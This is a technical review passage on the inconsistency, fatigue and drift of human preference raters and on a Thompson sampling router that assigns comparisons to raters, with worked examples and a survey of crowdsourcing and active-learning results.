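Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many answers in preference data don't reflect lasting preferences. They looked for cases where the same person had rated similar material twice in PRISM's ratings of AI responses and PluriHarms' ratings of how harmful prompts are. Both datasets use 100-point scales. They used a language model to measure how similar the prompts were in meaning, and counted a similar pair as inconsistent if the rater's two scores were at least 15 points apart. This was true of 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

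Both figures include differences that make sense. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs had the same response, so the rater may have had a good reason to change the score in the other 71. The PluriHarms figure comes from seven pairs of prompts. In four of them, the researchers considered one prompt more harmful, and about 106 of the 240 inconsistent ratings differed in the direction they expected. The other three pairs had equivalent prompts in different words. For these pairs, 29.2% of ratings differed by more than 15 points and 16.7% by more than 30, which is better evidence of inconsistency.

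The PRISM figure also depends on which pairs are included. In a robustness check with the same similarity threshold but a larger set of 43,933 pairs, the rate was 54.9%. The larger set presumably includes responses from different models to the same prompt, which a rater should often score differently.

In 44 of the inconsistent PRISM cases, the prompt, response and model were all identical. The scores differed by 35 points on average, and one person scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues attribute 25 of these cases, all involving pleasantries or simple facts, to the lack of any real preference, and another 14 to preferences that people form on the spot. The 44 cases exclude repeats with similar scores, so they show how large contradictions can be but can't be used to estimate how common they are.

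Some of these contradictions wouldn't affect comparisons at all, because a shift in a rater's whole scale cancels out, like the offsets in PEBS.

### When people repeat a comparison

Researchers rarely measure how well raters agree with themselves, as Shvets (2026) points out in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) is an exception. Ten people compared pairs of AI responses to their own past questions, then judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response both times in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. Agreement was 74% when they had first called one response much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better, but the difference could be due to chance in such a small sample.

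A match rate of 68% means that people pick their usual favourite about 80% of the time, by the same calculation as for agreement between two raters. The estimate is rough because people could also answer "about the same" the second time, which counted as a mismatch.

A larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), used moral choices instead of AI responses, asking people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. The analysis covered 404 people who had completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks, with six comparisons appearing twice in every session. People departed from their usual answer about 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the choice involved more trade-offs. An earlier study of the same kind, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), found that people took longer over their unstable answers, with an average of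 13.7 seconds in one scenario compared with 9.1 for stable ones, so haste doesn't explain the contradictions. They occur mainly on close comparisons, as they would if each rater's reliability were constant.

Some people were harder to predict than others, though. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's choices in each session, then compared people whose answers and fitted models were both stable with people whose answers and fitted models were both unstable. A neural network based on the Bradley–Terry model had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group. In three of four tests, errors for that group also increased with the number of choices since training.

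### Do inconsistent raters see less harm?

To study the effect on harm ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues used a different measure of inconsistency. They sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as self-harm and privacy, and calculated how much each rater's scores varied within a theme. They divided this by how much the same rater's scores varied within random sets of prompts. A ratio near 1 means the scores vary about as much within a theme as within a random set.

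Raters below the median ratio gave harm scores 13.2 points higher, on average, than raters above it. The correlation between a rater's ratio and average harm score was −0.65. The researchers conclude that inconsistent raters are systematically more lenient, so their errors don't cancel out.

However, this measure also penalises people who make careful distinctions. A rater who gives every prompt about weapons 100 and every prompt about privacy 0 has a ratio of 0, while one who gives 100 to the dangerous prompts within each theme and 0 to the harmless ones has a ratio of about 1. Raters who treat everything on a sensitive topic as harmful would tend to have both a low ratio and a high average score, which could produce the correlation even if nobody contradicted themselves.

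Ghafouri and colleagues also simulated panels of five raters who decided by majority whether a prompt was harmful, meaning a score above 50. They report that filtering out the high-ratio raters flipped the majority classification for 18.6% of prompts. The appendix lists 17 classifications that flipped with only low-ratio raters and 11 that flipped with only high-ratio raters, but it doesn't give the total number of prompts. The 18.6% could be 17 out of about 91 prompts, or both counts combined out of about 150. In the second case, filtering out the high-ratio raters flipped only about 11%. The paper gives no figure for removing half the raters at random, which would flip some close classifications too. The result doesn't show that filtering makes the labels more accurate, and whether developers should filter out dissenting raters at all is a separate question.

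### Traits and track records

Ghafouri and colleagues tested whether ethnicity, gender, age, education, income, politics, religion and several psychological and behavioural measures predicted the ratios of 97 PluriHarms raters. None had a statistically significant effect at the 5% level. This fits Raj's finding that demographics explain little about how people use a rating scale, and it means a developer can't screen out inconsistent raters by their background.

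The researchers go further and conclude that inconsistency is "not a stable individual trait". Their own model suggests otherwise. After accounting for traits, it splits the remaining variance in the ratio into 0.008 between raters, 0.036 between themes and 0.026 that neither explains. A rater's average over n themes therefore reflects lasting differences between raters to the extent of

0.008 / (0.008 + 0.026/n),

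once we adjust for the themes. This share is 24% for one theme, 61% for five and 88% for 23, the average number per rater. The true shares are probably lower because one prompt can belong to several themes, so the observations overlap. Still, the data support the claim that traits don't predict inconsistency, and not the claim that a rater's own record doesn't.

*A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016) found that crowdworkers' early accuracy predicted their later accuracy. Workers wrote questions and answers about images over three months, and other workers voted on whether they were correct. The researchers used each person's accuracy on their first five tasks, about 70 question–answer pairs, to predict their accuracy on the last tenth of their tasks. The average error was 3.4 percentage points, compared with 6.9 when they predicted the overall average for everyone.

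The test covered only workers who had completed at least 200 tasks, and they may be unusually steady. In a related experiment, the researchers showed workers their ratings and set an acceptance threshold of 96%. Of 267 workers, 200 stopped after falling below it. The tasks also had checkable answers, and no comparable long-term test exists for preference comparisons. But these results are the best evidence that a modest record can predict a rater's later work.

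### Fatigue, drift and context

A steady average over months can hide changes within a day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) identifies nine people in CIFAR-10H, a dataset of people's labels for small photographs, who passed the attention checks but whose accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second halves of a session. The paper selected these nine for their decline, so the result doesn't show how common it is. It also cites a study in which 197 radiologists reading mammograms correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy cases in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning.

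Fatigue can show in a rater's labels even when nobody knows the right answers. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three people labelled the sentiment of texts in batches. Their average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 at the start to between 1.7 and 1.9 by the sixth or seventh batch. For two of them, runs of five or more became more common in the batches where agreement fell most. A router could check for such runs, but even a careful rater who sees two responses in random order will produce runs that average two labels.

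Bias can shift as well. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two people marked which uses of a common rhetorical device in research papers they found annoying. One of them marked 5.6% of the items from 2026 in one batch and 10.0% in another on a different day, with no trend within either batch. The same person kept 67 of 80 labels on items repeated without notice, so a rater's bias can shift even when they mostly agree with their own earlier labels.

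Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that strain from distressing work may also change what raters prefer. They extend the Bradley–Terry model by giving each response a separate score for each state the rater may be in. If raters' states vary independently around a typical one, the effect resembles extra noise. If a whole team works under the same strain, its choices may shift in the same direction, and averaging won't remove the shift. This hypothesis has no data behind it yet, and testing it would require records of what raters had worked on before, which preference datasets usually lack.

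### How an old record misleads the router

An ordinary posterior gives a rater's first label the same weight as the latest one. Suppose a rater has answered 180 of 200 gold items correctly, so the posterior is Beta(181, 21), with a mean of 0.90. The rater's true accuracy then falls to 0.70. After 50 more gold items, 35 of them correct, the posterior is Beta(216, 36), with a mean of 0.86 and a standard deviation of 0.02. The true accuracy is now seven standard deviations below the mean, so Thompson sampling will almost never draw a value that low.

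If another rater is right 80% of the time, the router should now prefer that person. But the first rater's posterior mean takes 194 gold items after the change to fall to 0.80. If one comparison in 20 is a gold item, the rater will have judged about 3,900 comparisons by then.

The opposite mistake can last even longer. If a rater starts badly and then improves, the router may have stopped sending that person work, so it gets no new ratings that would show the improvement.

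### Remedies and the data they need

| Remedy | What it handles | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Discounting old labels | Lasting changes in reliability or bias | A steady supply of recent gold items or overlap |
| A term for time in the session | Fatigue that goes away after rest | Timestamps, and gold items throughout the session |
| Reliability by topic | Expertise that varies by subject | Enough labels from each rater on each topic |
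| Repeated items | Guessing and changes of mind | Extra answers, but no known right answers |

To discount old labels, the router can multiply the earlier counts of right and wrong answers by 0.98 before adding each new answer. The record then never counts for more than 50 answers, because 1/(1 − 0.98) is 50. In the example, the posterior mean falls to 0.80 after about 28 gold items instead of 194. For ordinary comparisons, the router can weight each comparison's term in BoRaEM's reliability formula by 0.98ⁿ, where n is the number of comparisons the rater has judged since then. If the discount depends on elapsed time instead, the posterior also widens while a rater is idle, so the router will eventually try that person again.

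The drawback of discounting is that the router's estimate of a steady rater's accuracy never becomes very precise. For a rater who is 90% accurate, the standard deviation of the estimate stays at about 0.04, whereas without discounting it would fall to 0.01 after 1,000 answers. The router therefore keeps giving work to worse raters, which tests whether they have improved.

Discounting also handles fatigue badly. A rater's latest labels may come from an afternoon when the rater was tired, and they would count most the next morning, when the rater has recovered. A term for time in the session would avoid this. Mou and colleagues use a more flexible method, a neural network that considers whether the expert's recent answers were right. On three tasks with simulated experts, it beat methods that ignore time. But it can only be used if the expert's answers can be checked afterwards, which for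 preference data usually means using gold items.

Keswani and colleagues point out that giving recent choices more weight is appropriate when a rater has really changed their mind, while random contradictions require methods that tolerate noise. The developer should also apply the discount only to the router's estimates. If a rater becomes careless in June, their labels from May are still good and should keep their full weight in training.

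Estimating a rater's reliability separately for each topic takes much more data. For a rater with a reliability of 1, spreading 50 well-chosen gold items over ten topics leaves five per topic and raises the standard error from 0.21 to 0.66. Keeping it at 0.21 for every topic would take 500 gold items per rater. A compromise is to pull each topic's estimate towards the rater's overall average, using the shrinkage formula from PEBS. If a rater's true reliabilities vary between topics with a standard deviation of 0.3, the formula gives a topic's own data a weight of 17% with five gold items on that topic and 67% with 50.

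The evidence that topics matter is mixed. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a 2024 workshop paper, adjusts the Bradley–Terry model for how well a rater's knowledge fits the question, and the resulting preference models give more weight to factual accuracy. In PluriHarms, inconsistency varied more between themes than between raters, but the theme effect applies to everyone, so choosing a different rater wouldn't remove it. If a rater does especially well on one theme, that effect is part of the unexplained 0.026, where the model can't separate it from noise.

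Repeating items shows how consistent a rater is without requiring known right answers. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend making 5% to 8% of each rater's items repeats, with at least 20 other items in between and at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater. That is enough to catch some people who guess, but not to rank the others. To distinguish a rater who gives the same answer again 80% of the time from one who does so 68% of the time, with a gap of two standard errors, the router would need about 105 repeats from each, or 2,100 comparisons per rater if 5% of items are repeats.

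Consistency is only indirect evidence of reliability. In *Active Learning of Ordinal Embeddings* (2022), a small study of football data, people who were less consistent with themselves also agreed less with others. But a rater who always picks the longer response would give the same answer whenever a comparison was repeated, even if the longer response was worse.

*Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) proposes checking a rater's consistency without exact repeats. A rater who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. The rater can't rely on remembering an earlier answer, and all three comparisons add new labels to the dataset. However, this check is weaker than exact repeats, because a rater who guesses will contradict half of their earlier answers on repeats but produce a circular preference in only a quarter of these triples.

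## How would a Thompson sampling router work, step by step?

The router below combines published parts, but nobody has published or tested the combination. The cycle of drawing, matching and updating comes from Valera and colleagues, and the weights come from Liu and colleagues' method for choosing comparisons and raters together. The rater model, σ(βd + b·x), adds biases to the Boltzmann-rational model.

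### The algorithm

1. Set a prior for the scores of the responses and for each rater's reliability β and biases b.
2. Assign the first comparisons at random, with overlap and gold items.
3. Fit a joint posterior over all scores, reliabilities and biases to the labels collected so far.
4. Draw one complete set of values from that posterior.
5. For every available rater and open comparison, calculate p = σ(βd + b·x) from the drawn values, and give the pair the weight β²p(1 − p).
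6. Find the matching with the highest total weight in which every comparison gets the required number of labels and no rater exceeds their limit.
7. Reassign a small, fixed share of the comparisons at random, add gold items and repeats, and record the assignment probabilities.
8. Send out the batch and collect the labels.
9. Return to step 3 until the budget runs out. Then fit the posterior once more and train the reward model on all the labels, with each rater's β and b in the formula.

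The weight in step 5 is the Fisher information about the quality difference, which suits a developer who corrects for bias in step 9.

For step 1, an existing reward model can supply the starting scores. A new rater starts with a bias of zero and the pool's average reliability, which the router fixes at 1 to set the scale. Since most AI responses appear in only one comparison, the router learns weights for a fixed set of features taken from a language model, as Liu and colleagues do, instead of a separate score for each response. Each label then also helps estimate the scores of other responses.

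For step 2, Liu and colleagues suggest starting with comparisons from varied topics and with several raters, and monitoring the smallest eigenvalue of the information matrix. This eigenvalue measures how much information the data contain about the least-explored combination of features. If it is close to zero, the router needs more random data before it starts choosing. The router should still limit how many raters judge the same pair. *Bayesian Decision Process for Cost-Efficient Dynamic Ranking via Crowdsourcing* (2016) warns that giving many workers the same pair just to find the unreliable ones quickly becomes expensive.

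### One round by hand

Suppose raters A and B have been on a project for weeks, and C is new. Three comparisons need one label each. A and B can take up to two comparisons this round, and C can take one. The only bias in the model is towards the response shown first. To keep the arithmetic short, each unknown has an independent normal posterior.

| Unknown | Mean | Standard deviation | Draw |
|---|---|---|---|
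| A's reliability | 1.5 | 0.1 | 1.4 |
| A's bias | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| B's reliability | 1.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| B's bias | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| C's reliability | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| C's bias | 0.0 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| d in comparison 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| d in comparison 2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| d in comparison 3 | −1.5 | 0.7 | −2.0 |

For A and comparison 2, the drawn values give p = σ(1.4 × 1.0 + 0.0) = 0.80, so the weight is 1.4² × 0.80 × 0.20, or 0.31. The full set of weights is:

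| Rater | Comparison 1 | Comparison 2 | Comparison 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| C | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.06 |

C has the highest weight on comparisons 1 and 2 but can take only one of them. The best matching assigns C to comparison 1, A to comparison 2 and B to comparison 3, for a total weight of 1.30. Swapping A and C lowers the total to 1.14.

B gets comparison 3 despite having the lowest drawn reliability. The second response is probably much better there, so A and C would almost certainly pick it, and the router would learn little from their answers about the size of the difference. B's bias toward the first response makes B's answer harder to predict and therefore more informative. This only works if the router's estimate of B's bias is about right.

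Now suppose C picks the first response in comparison 1. An exact update has no simple formula, but one step from the current means gives a good idea of it. Each mean changes by

variance × slope × (y − p) / (1 + p(1 − p)s²).

Here y is 1 because C picked the first response, and p, the probability of that choice when each unknown is at its mean, is 0.62. Each unknown's slope is how fast βd + b changes with it, which is d for the reliability, 1 for the bias and β for the quality difference. s² is the sum of each variance times its squared slope, which is 0.25 × 0.5² + 0.25 × 1² + 0.49 × 1² = 0.80.

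| Unknown | Before the label | After the label |
|---|---|---|
| d in comparison 1 | 0.50 ± 0.70 | 0.66 ± 0.67 |
| C's reliability | 1.00 ± 0.50 | 1.04 ± 0.50 |
| C's bias | 0.00 ± 0.50 | 0.08 ± 0.49 |

C's choice could mean that the first response is better or that C tends to pick first responses, so both estimates rise. Trying C made the estimate of d less precise than it would have been with A, since its standard deviation fell to 0.67 instead of 0.63. C's choice also provides almost no information about C's reliability, because comparison 1 is a near-tie.

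### The same round with point estimates

A router that used the means instead of the draws would calculate these weights:

| Rater | Comparison 1 | Comparison 2 | Comparison 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| B | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| C | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.15 |

A would take comparisons 1 and 2, B would take comparison 3, and C would get none. The router would start the next round with the same estimate of C and use C only when the others were busy. Valera and colleagues describe the same trap for judges.

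With Thompson sampling, C gets work whenever the reliability drawn for C is high enough. If all the other draws were at their means, C would need a draw above about 1.44, which happens in 19% of rounds.

### Drawing from the posterior

The model multiplies two unknowns, reliability and quality difference, so its exact posterior has no standard form. The router has to approximate it and can do so in several ways.

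The Laplace approximation is the simplest. It centers a normal distribution on the most probable values, and the distribution is narrow where the posterior has a sharp peak. For a logistic model with known features V, *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* gives the inverse of the covariance matrix as the prior's contribution plus the sum of p(1 − p)VVᵀ over all the data. If the router treats the scores as known, V consists of d and the bias features, and the router needs only a small matrix for each rater.

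However, treating the scores as known makes the router too confident about raters. Fitting scores and reliabilities together brings back the trade-off between high reliabilities and large quality differences, which a normal distribution represents badly. A normal distribution also allows negative reliabilities. C's reliability would be negative in 2% of draws, and because the weight contains β², a draw of −2 would make C look as valuable as a draw of 2. Working with the logarithm of β avoids negative values. Liu, Shi and Sun note in their 2026 review that researchers have not fully studied how good such local approximations are when the reward model is a deep network.

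Gibbs sampling would use the version of BoRaEM that draws each group of unknowns in turn. The distributions of the raters' parameters stay normal when biases are added, because βd + b·x is linear in β and b when the scores are fixed. The sampler takes many passes, but it can run overnight between batches and start from where it stopped the day before.

*Bayesian Decision Process for Cost-Efficient Dynamic Ranking via Crowdsourcing* does not use Gibbs sampling because its model, a Bayesian version of Crowd-BT, lacks the easy-to-sample conditional distributions that Gibbs sampling needs. Workers also wait online for their next pair and may leave if the calculation takes too long. The paper instead uses a formula to update a Beta distribution for each worker. Suppose a worker's chance of following quality is Beta(4, 2), with a mean of 0.67, and the current scores give response A a 75% chance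 of winning. If the worker picks A, the probability that they followed quality is 4 × 3 / (4 × 3 + 2 × 1), or 0.86. The formula counts this as 0.86 of a right answer, so the mean rises to 4.86/7, or 0.69. If the worker picks B, it counts as 0.40 of a right answer and the mean falls to 0.63.

For large reward models, an ensemble is more practical. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*, train several small networks on top of one frozen language model. A penalty keeps each network close to its own starting weights, so that the networks still differ where data are scarce. The algorithm draws from the posterior by picking one network at random. A router would pair each network with its own estimates of every rater's reliability and biases, so that the scores and reliabilities in each draw are consistent with each other.

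An ensemble can miss unlikely possibilities. Suppose a rater should get 2% of the work under the true posterior. With 20 independent networks, the chance that none of them selects this rater is 0.98²⁰, or 67%. The rater would then get no work until the networks changed. The random assignments in step 7 protect against this and against a wrong model. If 5% of comparisons go to one of 50 raters at random, every rater has at least a 0.1% chance of receiving any given comparison. The router can estimate the full assignment probabilities by repeating steps 4 to 7 many times with the saved posterior and counting the results.

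### Batches, pay and staff changes

With weekly batches, the router may have to assign a thousand comparisons before it receives any new labels. It is better to split the batch into, say, 20 blocks of 50 comparisons and make a new draw for each block from the same posterior. A rater who wins one draw in ten would then get work in about two blocks. With one draw for the whole batch, C could get a full week of work or none, depending on luck. Labels that arrive late enter the next fit.

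When a rater leaves, the router drops them from the matching but keeps its estimates of them, because step 9 uses those estimates to interpret their old labels.

Raters may charge different amounts, and the model of teachers by Freedman and colleagues allows for this. When matching raters to comparisons, the router can subtract from each weight the rater's fee multiplied by the value of a dollar, meaning the information a dollar would buy elsewhere in the project. Suppose a specialist's label has a weight of 0.5 and costs $3, while a generalist's has a weight of 0.25 and costs $1. If a dollar buys 0.1 elsewhere, the specialist is worth 0.2 after costs and the generalist 0.15. If it buys 0.2, the specialist is worth −0.1 and the generalist 0.05. The organiser can raise or lower the value of a dollar until the expected spending fits the budget. Dividing each weight by the fee would choose the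 generalist in both cases, even when there is money to spare.

Salaried raters cost the same whether or not they are working, so fees aren't the right measure for them. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) describes methods for this situation that distribute work evenly. The router can do something similar by giving each rater a minimum as well as a maximum number of comparisons.

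If a comparison needs several labels, the second is worth less than the first. If v is the variance of d, labels with total information I contribute ln(1 + vI), which is the determinant rule of Liu and colleagues for a single comparison. With v = 4 and I = 0.25 per label, the first label contributes 0.69, the second adds 0.41 and the third 0.29. The router can run one matching for the first labels, recalculate the weights, and run another for the second labels without giving any rater the same comparison twice. The same formula works if the router may leave some comparisons unlabelled. The plain weight β²p(1 − p) would not work there because it does not depend on v, so it would keep favouring a near-tie even after the router had estimated the quality difference precisely.

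Solving the matching also avoids a problem with picking the most useful item first and then the best annotator for it, as many of the methods in *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* do. With workload limits, this can use up the best rater's hours on comparisons that somebody else could have judged almost as well. The batch version of Liu and colleagues' algorithm takes the highest-scoring combinations of comparison and rater, but it has no workload limits, so it could give one person the entire batch.

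### When Thompson sampling explores too little

When assigning comparisons, Thompson sampling does not account for what a label would reveal about the rater, even though this information would help the router interpret all of that rater's other labels. Nothing in the method therefore prevented it from assigning C a near-tie in the worked round.

Exploration also slows down as the router becomes more confident. Russo designed a modified version, top-two Thompson sampling, to fix this. The algorithm makes a draw and notes which option comes first. It then flips a coin. On heads, it tests that option. On tails, it keeps drawing until a different option comes first, and tests that one instead. In the long run, half the tests go to the best option and most of the rest go to its closest rivals.

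Russo tested this in a simulation with five options that succeeded between 10% and 50% of the time. Ordinary Thompson sampling needed over 60% more measurements than the top-two version to reach 95% confidence about which option was best, and over 250% more to reach 99%. Jourdan, Degenne and colleagues (2022), in *Top Two Algorithms Revisited*, later extended the theoretical guarantees to any outcomes within fixed limits, including right and wrong answers to gold items. They also showed that the option with the best record so far can replace the first draw.

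In a pilot round, the organiser could use top-two sampling to decide who gets the next gold item. It is harder to use for a whole assignment because, with hundreds of comparisons, almost any second draw changes the matching somewhere, so redrawing until the matching differs would achieve little. The router could instead flip the coin separately for each comparison and, on tails, redraw until a different rater ranks first for that comparison.

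But top-two sampling is designed to find the best rater, while the developer wants good data from all of them. A knowledge-gradient rule instead makes the choice expected to improve the final result most. For every possible choice, it calculates how the posterior would change with each answer the rater might give, and how much the result would improve on average. The rule in *Bayesian Decision Process for Cost-Efficient Dynamic Ranking via Crowdsourcing* chooses a pair of items and a worker together, and measures the result by the expected accuracy of the final ranking.

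This rule considers only the benefit of the next label, but the benefit of learning about a worker comes later. In the paper's formulas, a worker's value depends on the mean of their Beta distribution, not its width, so a new worker with Beta(2, 1) and an experienced one with Beta(200, 100) have equal value. If the new worker's mean were slightly lower, the rule would choose the experienced worker for every pair that both could judge, much as a rule based on point estimates would. Freedman and colleagues avoid this by planning several steps ahead, but only in problems with very few items.

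A more efficient option is to include the rater's parameters in the information that the router maximises. In the update formula's notation, the weight becomes ln(1 + p(1 − p)s²), where s² is the combined uncertainty about d, β and b. If the router uses only the means from the worked round, C's weight on comparison 3 is now 0.18, compared with 0.12 for B and 0.10 for A. The best matching gives comparison 3 to C, without the need for a lucky draw, and the other two to A. Comparison 3 is also more informative about C's reliability, because a label on it would reduce the variance of that reliability by about 7%, compared with 1% for comparison 1.

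This weight has the opposite fault, because it rewards learning about a rater as much on the last day of a project as on the first. A router could use it early and gradually switch to the weight in step 5. The router would still need gold items, because comparison 3 reveals C's reliability only if the router's estimate of which response is better is correct.

### What is left of the regret proof

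Valera and colleagues proved their square-root bound by treating each round as a separate one-step problem. Most of what the proof relies on is missing here:

| The 2018 proof requires | For preference data |
|---|---|
| The router can calculate the utility of each decision | Nobody observes how much a label was worth |
| Earlier rounds don't change the value of an assignment | A label is worth less when earlier labels have settled the question |
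| The number of possible sets of cases is finite | Prompts and responses are free text |
| Draws come from the exact posterior | Draws come from an approximation |
| Each expert's parameters stay fixed | Raters tire and change |

The second difference is the hardest to fix. Labels affect the value of later labels, so the best plan may accept a poor round now to learn about a rater, and regret has to be calculated by comparing whole sequences of assignments instead of single rounds.

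One step of the argument still holds. If the model is right and the router draws from the exact posterior, the drawn values and the true values have the same distribution given the data, so the router picks each assignment with a probability equal to the posterior probability that it is the best one under the current weights. The warning about point estimates also applies here, as the worked round shows.

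Newer theorems cover Thompson sampling with preference data, but not the choice of rater. *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation* (Feng and Fu, 2025) proves a square-root bound for an algorithm that chooses which two sequences of actions to compare. All the answers in its model follow a single preference rule, so it makes no difference who gives them. *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues) adapts top-two sampling to preferences and bounds how far the final policy falls short of the best. Its method starts from a fixed dataset by a rater of limited competence, which is closer to the problem of unreliable raters, but the algorithm still chooses only what to compare.

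### Choosing the responses as well as the rater

Thompson sampling is already used in collecting preference data to choose which two responses to compare. SEA, the system that Liu, Chen and colleagues built, draws a reward model from its ensemble and picks the response that this model scores highest. How it picks the second response depends on who will judge. For users of a live chatbot, it draws again and picks the response that the drawn model scores highest, so that both responses are likely to be good. For paid raters, who can be shown bad responses without harm, it picks the response for which the ensemble is most uncertain about the outcome of the comparison.

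In tests on summarisation with models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, SEA needed a fifth to a half as many comparisons as a method that didn't actively choose its pairs. The method for live users produced the best responses during training, while the method for paid raters produced a better final model for the same number of comparisons. Most of these tests used a reward model in place of the raters, and one used GPT-4o mini.

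In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) compared more ways of choosing pairs. They generated responses to each prompt with 30 language models and had another language model judge the selected pairs. The table shows how much the resulting data improved a DPO-trained model's average score on four benchmarks and a reward model's score on RewardBench 2. All scores are on a 0-to-1 scale.

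| How the pair is chosen | Gain for the trained model | Gain for the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Double Thompson sampling: the favourites of two draws | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| The pair with the most uncertain outcome | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Reversed version: the best response in one draw, the worst in another | 0.127 | 0.312 |

Ordinary double Thompson sampling did worse than random selection on both measures. It finds good responses, but two good responses make a poor training example because they differ so little. The reversed version, which looks for large differences, did much better.

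As the third row shows, choosing the most uncertain comparisons helped the reward model slightly but gave the smallest gain for the model trained with DPO. A router that maximises information about quality may therefore suit developers who train a reward model better than those who use DPO.

These results also depend on artificial judges. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) tested active selection in simulated control tasks. With real labels from crowdworkers, none of its methods did better with active selection than with random selection. The paper leaves multiple raters to future work. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compared active and random selection for language models with equal budgets and found random selection hard to beat.

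Barnett and colleagues say that methods for choosing queries combine easily with their method for choosing teachers. The router could use one posterior for both choices. After step 4, it would use the drawn scores to choose a pair of responses for each prompt, then calculate the weights for all raters and match them as before. With 1,000 prompts and 100 raters, it would calculate 100,000 weights. Choosing the pair and the rater at the same time would be more thorough, but 30 responses per prompt form 435 pairs, so the router would have to calculate 43.5 million weights.

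The gains from the two methods partly overlap. If the router picks pairs with large quality differences, most raters will judge them correctly, whatever their reliability, so a developer who already selects such pairs gains less from choosing the rater. Routing should matter more when the pairs are fixed in advance or when the responses are close in quality.

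## Has choosing the rater been shown to beat random assignment?

In simulations, choosing the rater usually beats random assignment, sometimes by a wide margin. The evidence from real people's labels is much weaker. Most experiments give the algorithm each rater's reliability in advance, but an algorithm assigning preference comparisons would have to learn it. Some compare an algorithm that weights labels by reliability with random assignment that weights them equally, so part of the gain may come from the weighting.

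### Early tests in crowdsourcing

Crowdsourcing researchers tested the idea first. In simulations by Abraham and colleagues, Thompson sampling cost between 40% and 90% as much as choosing crowds at random, depending on how much the crowds differed. *Bandit-Based Task Assignment for Heterogeneous Crowdsourcing* (Zhang, Ma and Sugiyama, 2015) presents an algorithm for yes-or-no questions that chooses both the question and the individual rater, and learns how reliable each rater is on each type of question.

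At the start, every rater answers the same few questions of each type. The algorithm then repeatedly takes the question with the least certain answer and draws a rater at random, favoring raters who have tended to agree with the others. A rater who disagrees with the weighted vote gets a loss of 1. The algorithm divides this loss by the rater's chance of being drawn, to make up for the times it would have asked somebody else, so a rater with a 20% chance gets a recorded loss of 5. A rater's weight is e^(−ηL), where L is the total recorded loss and η is a learning rate that shrinks over time. With η at 0.1, a rater with a total loss of 10 has a weight of 0.37, compared with 1 for a rater with no losses.

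Zhang and colleagues prove that regret grows no faster than the square root of the budget. But their regret counts disagreements with the algorithm's own weighted vote, so the theorem guarantees agreement with that vote rather than accuracy. A rater who is right when the vote is wrong still gets a loss.

The tests used three standard datasets, with 30 to 50 simulated raters and three to five types of question. The baseline picked questions and raters at random and took a majority vote. In the six tests where many raters guessed or gave deliberately wrong answers, the algorithm beat this baseline and three earlier methods. In the three tests with better raters, almost every method did well. The algorithm always did worst without the opening phase in which everyone answers the same questions, which supports having raters answer some of the same questions when a router starts.

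One of the earlier methods, IEThresh, did worse than random assignment in all nine tests. It judged raters by their record on all previous questions, although each simulated rater was good at only one type of question. Choosing raters with the wrong model of their abilities can therefore work less well than assigning them at random.

The majority-vote baseline also exaggerates the benefit of choosing the rater. In one test, 50 raters were each always right on one of five types of question and guessed on the rest. Suppose each type has ten specialists and each question gets 15 labels, the largest budget in the tests. A majority vote among 15 random raters is right 79% of the time. But those 15 include at least one specialist for 98% of questions, so picking out the specialists' labels afterwards would give the right answer 99% of the time. At that budget, giving specialists' labels more weight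 could provide nearly all of the improvement. Choosing the rater mainly reduces the number of labels needed, because one specialist is enough to answer a question correctly.

Zhang and colleagues also used labels from real crowdworkers. In one dataset, 164 people judged whether one sentence followed from another, and every method worked well because many raters were reliable. In the other, 42 people answered 204 questions about either sports or makeup and cooking, and the new algorithm did best. However, not every rater had answered every question, so the researchers used another algorithm to fill in the missing labels, and the results depend partly on those labels.

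*Bayesian Decision Process for Cost-Efficient Dynamic Ranking via Crowdsourcing* is closer to preference data, because its raters compare pairs of items. Its algorithm chooses the pair and the rater together and learns each rater's reliability. In the simulations with raters of varying reliability, either 10 raters compared 10 items or 50 raters compared 100 items. On average, a rater had an 80% chance of judging by the items' quality and a 20% chance of judging by the reverse. The algorithm started with the exact distribution used to generate the raters, an advantage no real project would have.

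The random baseline in this paper is fairer because it uses the same statistical model as the paper's rule to interpret the answers, so both weight labels by reliability. The baseline picks the pair and the rater at random. The paper reports that its rule ranks items accurately at a lower labelling cost, on simulated and real data. Part of this advantage comes from choosing pairs. In a separate simulation with equally reliable raters, the rule still beat random selection by giving some closely matched pairs ten times as many comparisons as distant ones.

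### Simulated raters in reward learning

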